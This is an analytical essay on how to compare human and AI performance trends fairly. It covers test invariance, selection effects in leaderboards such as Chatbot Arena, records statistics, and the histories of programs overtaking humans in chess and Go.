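The evidence that the puzzles measure general intelligence is their correlation with other mental tests, among people who took them at around the same time. Comparing generations requires an additional assumption, which psychologists call *measurement invariance*. Two people of equal ability from different generations must have the same chance of answering each question correctly:

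P(correct | ability, 1950) = P(correct | ability, 2000).

If children in 2000 have had more practice with abstract puzzles than earlier generations, their scores will be higher even if their ability is not. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) tested the assumption that people of equal ability get the same expected score whatever their generation. They found in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* that it generally failed. At least part of the rise in IQ scores therefore reflected changes in how people handled particular tests. Practice and schooling may also have made people better at abstract thinking, which would be a real gain, though a narrower one than the IQ scores suggest.

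Falling scores need the same caution. Schleicher reports an increase in "hasty reading", in which students give fast, wrong answers. Suppose a student gets 70% of questions right when trying. If the student starts rushing through a tenth of the test and gets 25% of those questions right, the overall score falls to 65.5%, even though the student's ability to read carefully may not have changed.

It is unclear whether a chart of human intelligence should correct for this. Burnell and colleagues count attention as one of their ten abilities, and a student who can no longer concentrate on a page has lost an important ability. Reading scores fell most on tasks that need sustained attention, such as weighing several pieces of evidence. A practical way to separate ability from effort would be to pay a random half of the students for correct answers. If their scores recovered, the fall would be mostly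 due to reduced effort.

The causes of the decline remain unclear. Schleicher suggests screen use, less reading for pleasure and more absence from school. The pandemic probably contributed, but scores in many countries were falling before it, and the length of school closures has no simple relationship with the reading results.

### People who learn from AI

AI may be changing the human trend line. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and professionals soon began studying with similar programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with the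 program's own choice.

Human Go players made markedly better moves after AI overtook them. They also played new moves more often, and these were better than earlier novelties. The moves were rated by an AI, whose ratings tend to be higher for players who imitate AI, so part of the gain could come from memorised openings. But the AI is far stronger than any human player, and a move it rates highly usually does improve the chance of winning. People have also always learned Go by imitating good moves.

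Chess and Go players who learned from a program belong on the human line, just as those who learned from books do, because the test is how well a person plays without AI help. However, the two lines are no longer independent, since a better machine can raise the human score a few years later. A person who began training after 2016 is a poor guide to how good people would have become without AI.

The effect may not be positive. In PISA 2025, students who said they used AI to draft their writing assignments scored lower than those who said they did not. This doesn't show that AI harmed anyone, because weaker students may be more likely to ask for help. Among frequent users, those who used AI to learn and had lessons in judging its answers tended to do better than those without such lessons, but better schools may be more likely to offer them.

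### People who work with AI

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same tools during the test, which seems fair when the tool is a calculator. They also note that modern AI systems can call on other AI systems. If people may do the same, a "human" score could come almost entirely from a chatbot. People tested for the human line should therefore be allowed ordinary tools such as a calculator, reference books or a programming language, but no AI models.

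Enforcing that rule is difficult. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowdworkers used a language model on a summarising task meant to collect human writing. If that happens in a baseline study, the researchers are comparing AI with a mixture of people and AI. Supervised testing prevents this but costs more.

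Professionals may not agree to work unaided. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower. It began a larger experiment that August, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think this probably led them to underestimate how much AI speeds people up, because those who expect to gain the most from it are the most likely to stay away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. A chart of unaided professionals has the same problem, because those willing to work without AI become less typical of their profession each year.

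METR avoided the problem in a November 2026 pilot by giving everyone AI, as reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

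Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the two models as assistants, at least on this one task. It does not measure the people's own ability, because nobody worked unaided. It also does not show that Fable 5 is 1.8 times as capable. If two of the eight hours were spent on thinking that neither model could shorten, the remaining work fell from 6 hours to 2.4, so the newer model made that part 2.5 times as fast. The larger the share of the job that only the person can do, the more the overall figure understates the model's improvement.

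Results from people working with AI need a third line, because on the human line they would make people seem to improve whenever a company released a better model, and on the AI line they would credit the machine with the person's work. Each point on the third line should be labeled with the model people used and how long they had, since a score for "a person with AI" means little without that.

With T(t) for the score of people working with AI, and H(t) and M(t) for people and AI working alone, the third line makes two useful comparisons possible:

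T(t) − H(t) = what people gain from having AI

T(t) − M(t) = what AI gains from having people

In principle, T should be at least as high as the other two, because a team could always leave the job to whichever member is better at it. In practice, people don't always know when to trust the machine, and checking its work takes time. In the early 2025 slowdown among developers, for example, the team did worse than the person alone.

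The second difference, T − M, matters most once AI has passed unaided people. If T is still well above M, people contribute something the machine lacks, and an employer has a reason to keep both. If the difference shrinks to zero, the machine does just as well alone. That can happen soon after M passes H or years later, and a chart with only those two lines can't show which.

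## What picking the best of each year does to the line

Liu and Shi's rule is to plot each group's highest score every year. That score depends on how good the group is and how many of its members took the test. A researcher who tests more people will usually find a higher top score, even if people in general are no cleverer.

### The expected best of a group

Suppose scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as on an IQ test. About 98.6% of people then score below 133. The chance that 50 people picked at random all score below 133 is 0.986⁵⁰, or about a half, so the best of the 50 is as likely to be above 133 as below it. The average top score over many such groups is slightly higher:

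expected best = mean + eₙ × standard deviation

The multiplier eₙ depends only on n, the number of people tested. It has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives tables and methods for working it out.

| Number tested | eₙ | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 112.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 117.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 133.7 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 139.7 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 141.2 |
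| 1,000 | 3.24 | 148.6 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 196.7 |

Nobody can check whether the bell curve holds as far out as the last row. If it does, the best of everyone alive should score over 50 points higher than the best of the 150 people Liu and Shi reported testing.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. If the number of models rises from 5 to 200 a year, the expected best score rises by about 1.6 standard deviations, or 24 points on this scale, with no change in the typical model. Suppose researchers also test 150 new people every year, and people and models have the same mean and spread. The human line stays near 140, while the AI line starts at 117 and passes the human line once there are more than 150 models a year. Curve A on the chart shows AI overtaking people even though their score distributions are always identical.

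A growing pool can also make the line look like the early part of curve C. If the number of models grows from 10 to 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, the expected best score rises from 123.1 to 137.6, 148.6 and 157.8. The gains shrink from 14.5 to 11.0 to 9.2 points, so the line seems to be levelling off, even though the scale has no ceiling and individual models have not changed.

### Spread, shared methods and other shapes

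For large groups, the statistician Hjort (2026), in *Anyone for chess?*, uses the approximation

expected best ≈ mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln n).

The formula gives too high a value for small groups (2.80 instead of 2.25 for 50 people), but it shows why spread matters so much. The bonus is proportional to the standard deviation, but grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. Hjort imagines two countries with a mean of 100 and standard deviations of 15 and 16, and writes that the first needs a 15% bigger population to produce an equally good top scorer. That seems to be a slip, because his formula requires the *logarithm* of its population to be 14% larger. If the second country has a million people, the first needs about 6.7 million.

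The top score among AI models could likewise rise because the models became more varied. With 50 models and a constant average of 100, raising the standard deviation from 15 to 20 lifts the expected top score from 134 to 145.

These calculations assume that scores are independent, but AI models are far from independent. Companies use similar methods and training data, and many models are modified copies of others. Each score therefore has a shared part and an individual part, and picking the best selects only on the individual part. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, Hjort's formula multiplies the bonus by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, going from 5 to 200 models adds about 17 points instead of 24. Applying this correction to a standard deviation estimated from a single year's models would count the correlation twice, because the shared part doesn't affect the spread within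 that year.

The bell curve is an assumption too. The effect of going from 5 to 200 models, measured in standard deviations, varies greatly with the shape of the distribution:

| Shape of the distribution | Rise in the expected best |
|---|---|
| Uniform (all scores between two limits equally likely) | 0.6 |
| Bell curve | 1.6 |
| Exponential (a long upper tail) | 3.6 |

The first row is closer to a test with a low ceiling, and the third is closer to a field in which a few systems are far ahead of the rest.

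A more basic problem with treating models as random draws is that a handful of companies spend enormous sums trying to build the top model, and another 195 small models from other developers may have no chance of beating it. The 24 points therefore illustrate the possible effect of a growing pool, not how much of AI's actual progress came from it.

### What chess players show about group size

Chess is useful for checking this effect in real data because federations rate many players, in groups of very different sizes. Charness and Gerchak (1996), in *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance*, calculated that for several common distributions the expected best rises roughly with the logarithm of group size, with a slope of about 0.7 standard deviations. That is close to the effect of a tenfold increase on a bell curve, where going from 100 to 1,000 people adds 0.73 standard deviations.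 Their rule very closely predicted the differences in top performance between countries and between men and women.

In *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009), Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues applied the idea to the German ratings of 113,386 men and 7,013 women. They paired the top 100 men with the top 100 women by rank, and the men led by an average of 353 points. Group size alone predicted a lead of 341 points, and the researchers attributed 96% of the gap to it.

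Later work has mostly found a smaller share. The weak point is the bell curve, which *Analyzing Gender Gap in Chess* (2023) accepts for most German players but not for the very best, who matter here. A method that Michael Knapp published in 2010 assumes no curve. It ranks men and women in one list, works out which ranks the women would hold if their places were random, and compares these with their real ranks. On the same German data, it attributed 67% of the gap to the difference in the numbers of men and women. Blanch and Comas (2023), in *A Spatial Analysis of Sex Differences in Chess Expertise Across 24 Countries*, list results from this method for 112,258 players. The share ranged from 53% in Russia to 88% in Slovakia and averaged 73%.

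The chess grandmaster David Smerdon objects in *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2* that ranking players discards information. When he wrote, Magnus Carlsen was rated 70 points above the world's second-best player, who was one point above the third, but in a ranking the two gaps are equal. The method behind the 24-country figures partly addresses this objection by converting the expected ranks back into ratings.

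The pools of men and women also differ in age and in the spread of their ratings. Chassy (2023), in *Gender Differences*, used Knapp's method on 140,367 active players worldwide and again got 73%. But the women averaged 20 years old and the men 31, and around the ages when players peak, women tended to match men in average rating. Hjort looked only at the 14,671 men and 753 women rated above 2100 in January 2026. The men's ratings had a standard deviation of 120 points and the women's 98, and he thinks this difference is the main reason for the gap at the very top. His model fits the ratings well, but it does not explain why the spreads differ.

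Adding more people of the same kind to a group raises its expected best but doesn't change its expected mean, so group size cannot explain a gap between averages. Among young American chess players, the gap is already there when children enter their first tournaments. The researchers interviewed for ChessBase's *The Hidden Pattern* ran simulations and ruled out participation numbers as the cause.

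The studies' estimates of the effect range from about half of the gap at the top to nearly all of it. Even the lowest is large enough to justify printing the number of systems and people tested beside every point on a yearly chart. The chess data also give a reason to check whether the new entrants resemble the old ones. If the number of models doubles from 100 to 200 but the added 100 are small ones designed for phones, the expected best will rise less than the formula predicts.

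### When the winner was lucky

Every test has some error, so the system with the top score may not really be better than the others. It is more likely than the rest to have been lucky.

Suppose 20 systems all have a true score of 50, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected top score is 50 + 1.867 × 3, or 55.6. A chart of each year's top score would overstate the frontier by 5.6 points on average, even though each score is as likely to be too low as too high.

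Testing the winner again removes the error. Its second score has an expected value of 50, because the luck that made it the winner does not carry over. The researcher should plot the second score alone, since the average of the two would still be 2.8 points too high. The researcher should also decide beforehand to use the retest. Retesting the top five and keeping the highest new score would bring back part of the error.

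Usually the systems differ in ability as well. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 4, the observed scores have one of √(4² + 3²) = 5. The expected top score among 20 systems is then 59.3. On average, only a share of the winner's lead over the mean is real:

real share = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance) = 16 ÷ 25 = 64%

The winner's expected true score is therefore 56.0, and a single test overstates it by about 3.4 points. If AI gains 5 points a year and the human line is an average without this upward bias, AI will appear to cross the human line about eight months before it does.

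The winner of the first test will often not win the second. In this example, the correlation between two rounds of testing is 0.64. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the correlation must be about 0.85 for an even chance that the same contestant comes first both times among 20, and 0.89 among 50. A change of leader is therefore weak evidence that the old leader has got worse or that a rival has improved.

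### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The largest dispute about this kind of selection in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that gives models Elo-like scores based on users' votes in battles between two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

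"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers could enter several versions of a model in Chatbot Arena under false names, look at the scores and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including a separate leaderboard for models that read images brings Meta's total to 43.

Singh and colleagues then simulated the benefit, but their paper gives two different figures for it. The summary of findings says that 10 versions raise the best score by about 100 points, while the main text says that 20 versions raise it by about 50. Dividing by eₙ gives a standard deviation between versions of 65 points for the first figure and only 27 for the second. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers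 picked the variance themselves, so the simulated gain was not a measurement of anything on the site. The simulation shows the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the actual variance between versions, which has to be measured.

The researchers also ran a real experiment, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points each, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. If these are the usual 95% margins, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a developer can still use this noise to gain places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though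 some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

LMArena estimates the bias at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and says it falls to zero as new votes arrive. The formula gives the same figure for 50 equally good versions whose scores have a standard error of 5 points. New votes work like a retest of the winner. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. If the 3,000 old votes still count alongside the 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the bias remains, or between 6 and 7 points, whereas dropping the old votes would remove it at once.

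LMArena also argues that helping developers find their best model is good. For a yearly chart, this is right as long as the public gets the version that won. A version that is really better belongs on the frontier no matter how many others the company discarded, and only the part of its score that came from luck distorts the chart. But Singh and colleagues point out that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

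"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends publishing every score and setting a limit, such as three private versions per developer at a time. If all the versions are equally good, the best score among three is expected to exceed their true level by 0.85 standard errors, compared with 2.00 for the best of 27. Publishing every score would help more than the limit, because anyone could then correct for the number of attempts.

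A developer that tests more versions also collects more user questions to train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena responds that this result may not apply to the live site, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge. If it does apply, new votes would not correct the model's score, because the model would keep its advantage on every retest that used the same kind of question.

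### Records and lines that cannot fall

A best-so-far line rises whenever a system sets a record, and records happen even when nothing is improving. Among n draws from an unchanging distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the latest one is a record is 1/n. *Extremes and Records* (2019) adds up these chances to get the expected number of records:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

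For 50 draws, the expected number of records is about 4.5, counting the first draw. This holds for any continuous distribution. About half of the expected records come in the first five draws and the rest are spread over the other 45, so the line climbs quickly at first and then seems to stall.

If more models come out each year, new records can keep appearing even when models aren't improving. *Records in a changing world* explains that in that case, the chance of a record in a given year is that year's share of all entrants so far. If 300 models came out in earlier years and 200 come out this year, the chance of a record this year is 40%. If the number of new models doubles every year, the chance never drops below 50%.

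This gives researchers a test for real progress. If nothing improves and the pool of attempts stays the same size, the chance that ten years in a row each set a record is 1 in 3.6 million. If the pool doubles every year, the chance is about 1 in 300. Both are small enough to reject luck, but the growing pool makes the streak about 12,000 times as likely. To apply the test, researchers need the number of attempts, which AI companies rarely publish.

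Sports researchers have the same difficulty, because leaderboards usually keep only the best performances. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) describes a study that compared athletics records with simulated results from athletes whose abilities never changed. Real records improved faster than simulated ones in only some events. An earlier analysis of Olympic records estimated that the population grew by about 8% between Games. In the long run, that growth alone would produce a record at only about 7% of Games, much less often than athletes actually broke records.

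Test error is especially harmful to a best-so-far line because a lucky score stays on it. Suppose researchers test 20 new systems every year, all with a true score of 50 and a test error of 3 points. The best score each year stays near 55.6, but the best so far rises from 55.6 in the first year to 57.5 by the fifth and 58.2 by the tenth. All of that rise comes from test error, and retesting each apparent record before adding it to the chart would remove nearly all of it.

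An extreme record can also hide later progress. Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, has held the record for human lifespan since the 1990s, and the runner-up died at 119. In simulations for *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a gap that large appeared in about 0.02% of samples. The record may be an error, a real exception or a sign that the model of ageing is wrong. A chart of the oldest person ever would have been flat for decades even if very old people were living longer.

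### Alternatives to the best score

Researchers can replace the maximum with a measure that depends less on one system. The table shows the expected values for three pool sizes, again with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. They come from the expected scores by rank that the University of Washington publishes.

| Models in the pool | Median | 90th percentile | Mean of the top three | Best |
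|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 122.3 | 114.9 | 122.3 |
| 19 | 100 | 120.7 | 121.6 | 127.7 |
| 39 | 100 | 119.9 | 127.0 | 132.3 |

The median does not move as the pool grows, and the 90th percentile settles near 119 (in a pool of nine, it is the best model). The mean of the top three rises by 12 points, compared with 10 for the best score, because the third-best model in a small pool is quite ordinary and is quickly displaced by better ones as the pool grows. Averaging the top three is therefore slightly more sensitive to pool size than taking the best score, but it reduces the effect of luck. Among 20 systems that all have a true score of 50 and a test error of 3, the top three average 54.4, compared with 55.6 for the winner.

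However, weak entrants can drag down the median and the percentile. Suppose ten models score 80 one year. The next year, ten new models score 85, but developers also release 190 small, cheap models that score 40. The median and the 90th percentile both fall from 80 to 40, even though the best AI improved.

The best system is still the right one to plot when asking whether AI will pass people, because a single system is enough to do it. Retesting that system can remove the luck from its score. To find out how much of the rise comes from a larger pool, researchers can draw the same number of models at random from each year, say five, record the best score, and average it over thousands of draws. In the example with 5 models one year and 200 in a later one, the average best of five is about 117 in both years, so the 24-point rise came from the larger pool. The human line needs the same equal-sized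 samples if researchers test more people in some years than in others.

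## Chess, Go and other games: where both lines have been drawn

Board games come closest to the yearly chart that Liu and Shi proposed. Every year has a top player and a top program, both play by the same rules, and Elo ratings turn their results into numbers. In chess, the two lines cover more than half a century and crossed about twenty years ago.

| Date | Best program | Rating | Top-rated person | Rating |
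|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Various | 800–1200 (estimates) | Leading grandmasters | About 2700 (later estimates) |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | Garry Kasparov | About 2710 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | None | Garry Kasparov | 2795 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Veselin Topalov | About 2810 |
| 2020 | Leader of the Swedish list | 3558 | Magnus Carlsen | About 2860 |
| 2026 | Stockfish 19 | 3905 (another list) | Magnus Carlsen | 2804 |

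The earliest ratings of chess programs are little better than guesses. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that studies long-run trends in AI, found no transparent source for them. Better ratings start in 1984, with the first of the Swedish Chess Computer Association's yearly lists. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* plots the top entry from each year's list, starting with the Super Constellation, which ran on a 4 MHz processor.

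The date of the crossing depends on how it is defined. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, the first time a reigning world champion had lost a match to a computer, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). Kasparov was rated 2795 at the time (Stafford, *Superhuman intelligence already exists*). By the Elo formula, Deep Blue's score corresponds to a lead of about 58 points. But with only six games, Deep Blue could have been anywhere from roughly 150 points weaker than Kasparov to 300 points stronger.

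Vladimir Kramnik still drew a match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew one with Deep Junior in 2003. Then Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, 4–2 in 2006. Programs passed the best humans in rating at about the same time. *A closer look at chess scalings* puts the crossing at 2005, with the program Shredder 9, and AI Impacts puts it at 2006, when Rybka passed Kasparov's record rating of 2851.

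The human line has hardly moved since. Carlsen set the current record of 2882 in 2014. He had 2840 in March 2026, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026), and 2804 in December, his lowest since November 2010. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts his two nearest rivals 12 points behind. The world champion is not Carlsen but Gukesh Dommaraju, who began defending his title against Javokhir Sindarov in November, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Match* (2026). In the 1990s the choice between the champion and the top-rated player could have affected the date of the crossing, but the programs are now too far ahead for it to matter.

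### Two rating lists with no shared zero

Nobody has measured the 1,101-point lead that the last row of the table suggests. Elo predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so each list could start from any number. The world chess federation rates people against people and the engine lists rate programs against programs, so only games between the two groups can connect the scales.

The Swedish association made that connection by having programs play Swedish tournament players, mainly around 1990. In 2000 it lowered every rating on its list by 100 points to fit later results against people. Programs were gaining about 50 points a year, so a 100-point error would move the crossing by about two years.

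Renewing the link between human and engine ratings today would take a huge number of games, because a person rated 1,000 points below a program should score about 0.3%, or one draw in 160 games. The engine lists have meanwhile diverged. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. The two lists use different starting positions and opponents. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, rates it at 3875 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because no realistic human equivalent exists.

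Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2026) combines two sources. The figures up to 2019 were copied by hand from a Chess.com video, which drew mainly on the Swedish list. Later figures come directly from the Swedish list, so both parts rest mainly on the same source. Adding Pohl's figures to the end, as the table above does, creates a jump that doesn't come from better chess.

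Draws also make it hard to compare the strongest programs. Two nearly perfect programs that start from the normal position draw almost every game, so a difference in strength barely affects the score. Testers therefore start from positions that favour one side and let each program play both sides. In Pohl's tests of Stockfish, 63% of 39,000 games still ended in draws. White, which began with the advantage, won 14,231 games, and Black won 41.

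The choice of openings also affects the size of a rating gap. Suppose one program never loses to another and wins 10% of games from unbalanced positions. It scores 55%, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. If it wins only 1% of games from the normal starting position, its lead is about 3 points.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go players have ranks instead of a single worldwide rating. The ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then through the amateur dan ranks to professional 9 dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, which lets researchers estimate a program's strength from games against much better players.

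computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses such games to draw a line. At the end of 1997, for example, three trainee professionals from Taiwan each gave Handtalk, then the leading program, an 11-stone start. Two of them lost. The chart treats the trainees as amateur 6 dan and counts one stone as one rank, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu, a moderate amateur level. The method assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level, and it mixes several national ranking systems that differ considerably.

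DeepMind's AlphaGo then covered the last part of the range very quickly. The ratings here are DeepMind's own, on a scale where the best professionals were rated about 3600.

| Date | Version | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | Beat European champion Fan Hui 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 4858 | Beat top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 |
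| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* notes that Fan Hui also won two of five informal games with less time per move, which fits a program that was strong but not yet superhuman. By DeepMind's ratings, the crossing came between October 2015 and March 2016. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, preferred 2017 because Ke Jie was the top-ranked player. A three-game match is weak evidence, so Grace added an indirect argument. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. If that older version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero should win more than half against him.

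This reasoning assumes that players can be ranked in a single order of strength, which is not always true in Go. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, an open-source successor to AlphaGo that beats professionals easily. Pelrine used a strategy that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. A rating measures how a program does against typical opponents, and an opponent who has studied the program may do much better than they do.

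### How long programs took to cross the human range

AI Impacts estimated how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner, about 1956 | Near the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 or earlier | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 |
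| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Beat a strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

The starting points are the weakest part of these estimates. For chess, the estimate relies on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts a machine at 800 in 1957 without a source. For Go, Grace had no evidence showing when programs reached beginner level, only informed guesses that they had passed it by 1987. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) drew mostly on Wikipedia, found several discrepancies there and called the data somewhat unreliable.

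The end points also differ between games. In the 1994 draughts match, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. The University of Alberta, where researchers built Chinook, considers it to have been clearly much stronger than any human by 1996. In StarCraft, a video game of fast-moving battles, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have ranked 13th in that year's championship standings. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, therefore claims only that AlphaStar played at a high professional level. The comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than human hands can.

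These problems could move an estimate by several years, but they can't account for the difference between 49 years and 3. The exception is ImageNet, a test in which the computer names what is in a photograph. AI Impacts (2020) measured a narrower range for it, from an untrained person to a trained one, so part of the contrast comes from how the range was defined. For the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* found that AI took two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beyond the world champion. Its guess for the whole range, starting from an ordinary player, was at least a decade.

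### Is the human range narrow?

These figures bear on a well-known claim about how suddenly AI will overtake people. In the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end of a long line. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar picture in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. On this scale, the difference between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny, and people notice it because they deal only with other people.

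AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the usual argument that human intelligence falls within a narrow band. According to that argument, all human brains have nearly the same design, so getting AI from the level of a dull person to that of a brilliant one should take little engineering compared with reaching the dull person's level. AI would then cross the human range "in a blink".

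*The range of human intelligence* objects that similar designs can perform very differently. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't make the machine easy to design or improve. Runners' bodies are also nearly identical in design, yet the fastest people run a mile in about a quarter of the time that mediocre runners need. The paper accepts that large differences between people would exist whether or not improving on the brain was difficult, so they provide little evidence about the pace of AI.

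The record in games is more direct evidence, and it counts against a quick crossing of the human range. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found this evidence "very convincing" and looked for ways to reconcile it with the biological argument. In chess, programs spent 49 of the 63 years from 1957 to 2020 inside the human range. They spent almost no time below it, because the first complete programs already played like beginners. On the Elo scale, the human range runs from 800 to 2882, which is three quarters of the distance from a beginner to the best program of 2020. Unlike the number of years, that fraction depends on the scale used.

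A defender of the narrow band can reply that a beginner and a champion differ mostly in how much they have practiced, whereas the village idiot and Einstein differ in ability. This is a good point, but practice would have to account for a very large part of the rating gap to save the narrow band. If the least gifted adult would reach a rating of 1600 and the most gifted 2800 after equal training, a program gaining 50 points a year would still need 24 years to cross that range.

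A stronger reply is that the years measure how long the research took. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and, after three days of training, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Researchers needed more than thirty years to take Go programs through the human range, but with the right method, one program crossed it in a few days. If AI research sped up greatly, the decades in the table would be a poor guide to how long the next crossing takes.

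Yudkowsky has since agreed that AI took longer than expected to get from village idiot to Einstein. Board games are a poor test of his separate claim that there is a long stretch above Einstein, because perfect play limits how far a program can surpass people.

### Before and after the crossing

Early forecasters had too little data to predict when chess programs would overtake the best human players. Programs gained 31 points a year between Moravec's estimate of 800 for 1957 and the Super Constellation's rating of 1631 in 1984. At that rate, they would have reached Kasparov's 1984 rating in 2019. Another common estimate puts the best programs at about 1400 in 1970. From that starting point, they gained only 16.5 points a year and would have reached Kasparov's rating in 2049. Programs actually gained 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006.

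A few years of consistent ratings made a big difference. *The range of human intelligence* reproduces a chart by the computer scientist L. Stephen Coles, apparently from before 1993, whose projection of the chess line turned out roughly right.

Go was harder to predict. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go ranks and forecast superhuman play in four years, which was only about a year too early. But progress then slowed, and extending the trend again in 2015 would probably have given a later and less accurate date. AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui became public in January 2016, less than two months before it beat Lee Sedol. After the announcement, one researcher in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) thought superhuman play was probably within reach.

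*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes Yudkowsky's view that AlphaGo contained little innovation and still "broke trends on Go performance". Some of the jump came from hardware. Programs at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, according to computer-go.info, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips eleven months later. A line for programs on equal hardware would have risen less steeply. For the chess line, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the gain in ratings to computing power and the rest to better programs.

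Chess programs did not slow down as they approached the human level. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found regular progress on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The most notable departure was a jump in 2008, worth about four years of ordinary progress, which came after programs had passed the human level. A rating of 2800 is close to the highest people have achieved, but the next 50 points were no harder for programs to gain.

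After the crossing, the Swedish ratings rose by another 656 points in 14 years, or 47 a year. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) forecast that this rise would soon end. It cited the computer scientist Ken Regan's estimate that perfect play corresponds to a rating of about 3600. DeepMind's AlphaZero was already near 3500, so at the usual 50 points a year, about two years of progress remained.

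Programs have kept improving for much longer than that. On Pohl's list, Stockfish rose from 3811 in June 2023 to 3905 in September 2026, about 29 points a year. These gains do not rule out Regan's ceiling, because Pohl's unbalanced openings leave more room to win than the normal starting position. But even if Regan is right, the ceiling is about 700 points above the best human rating.

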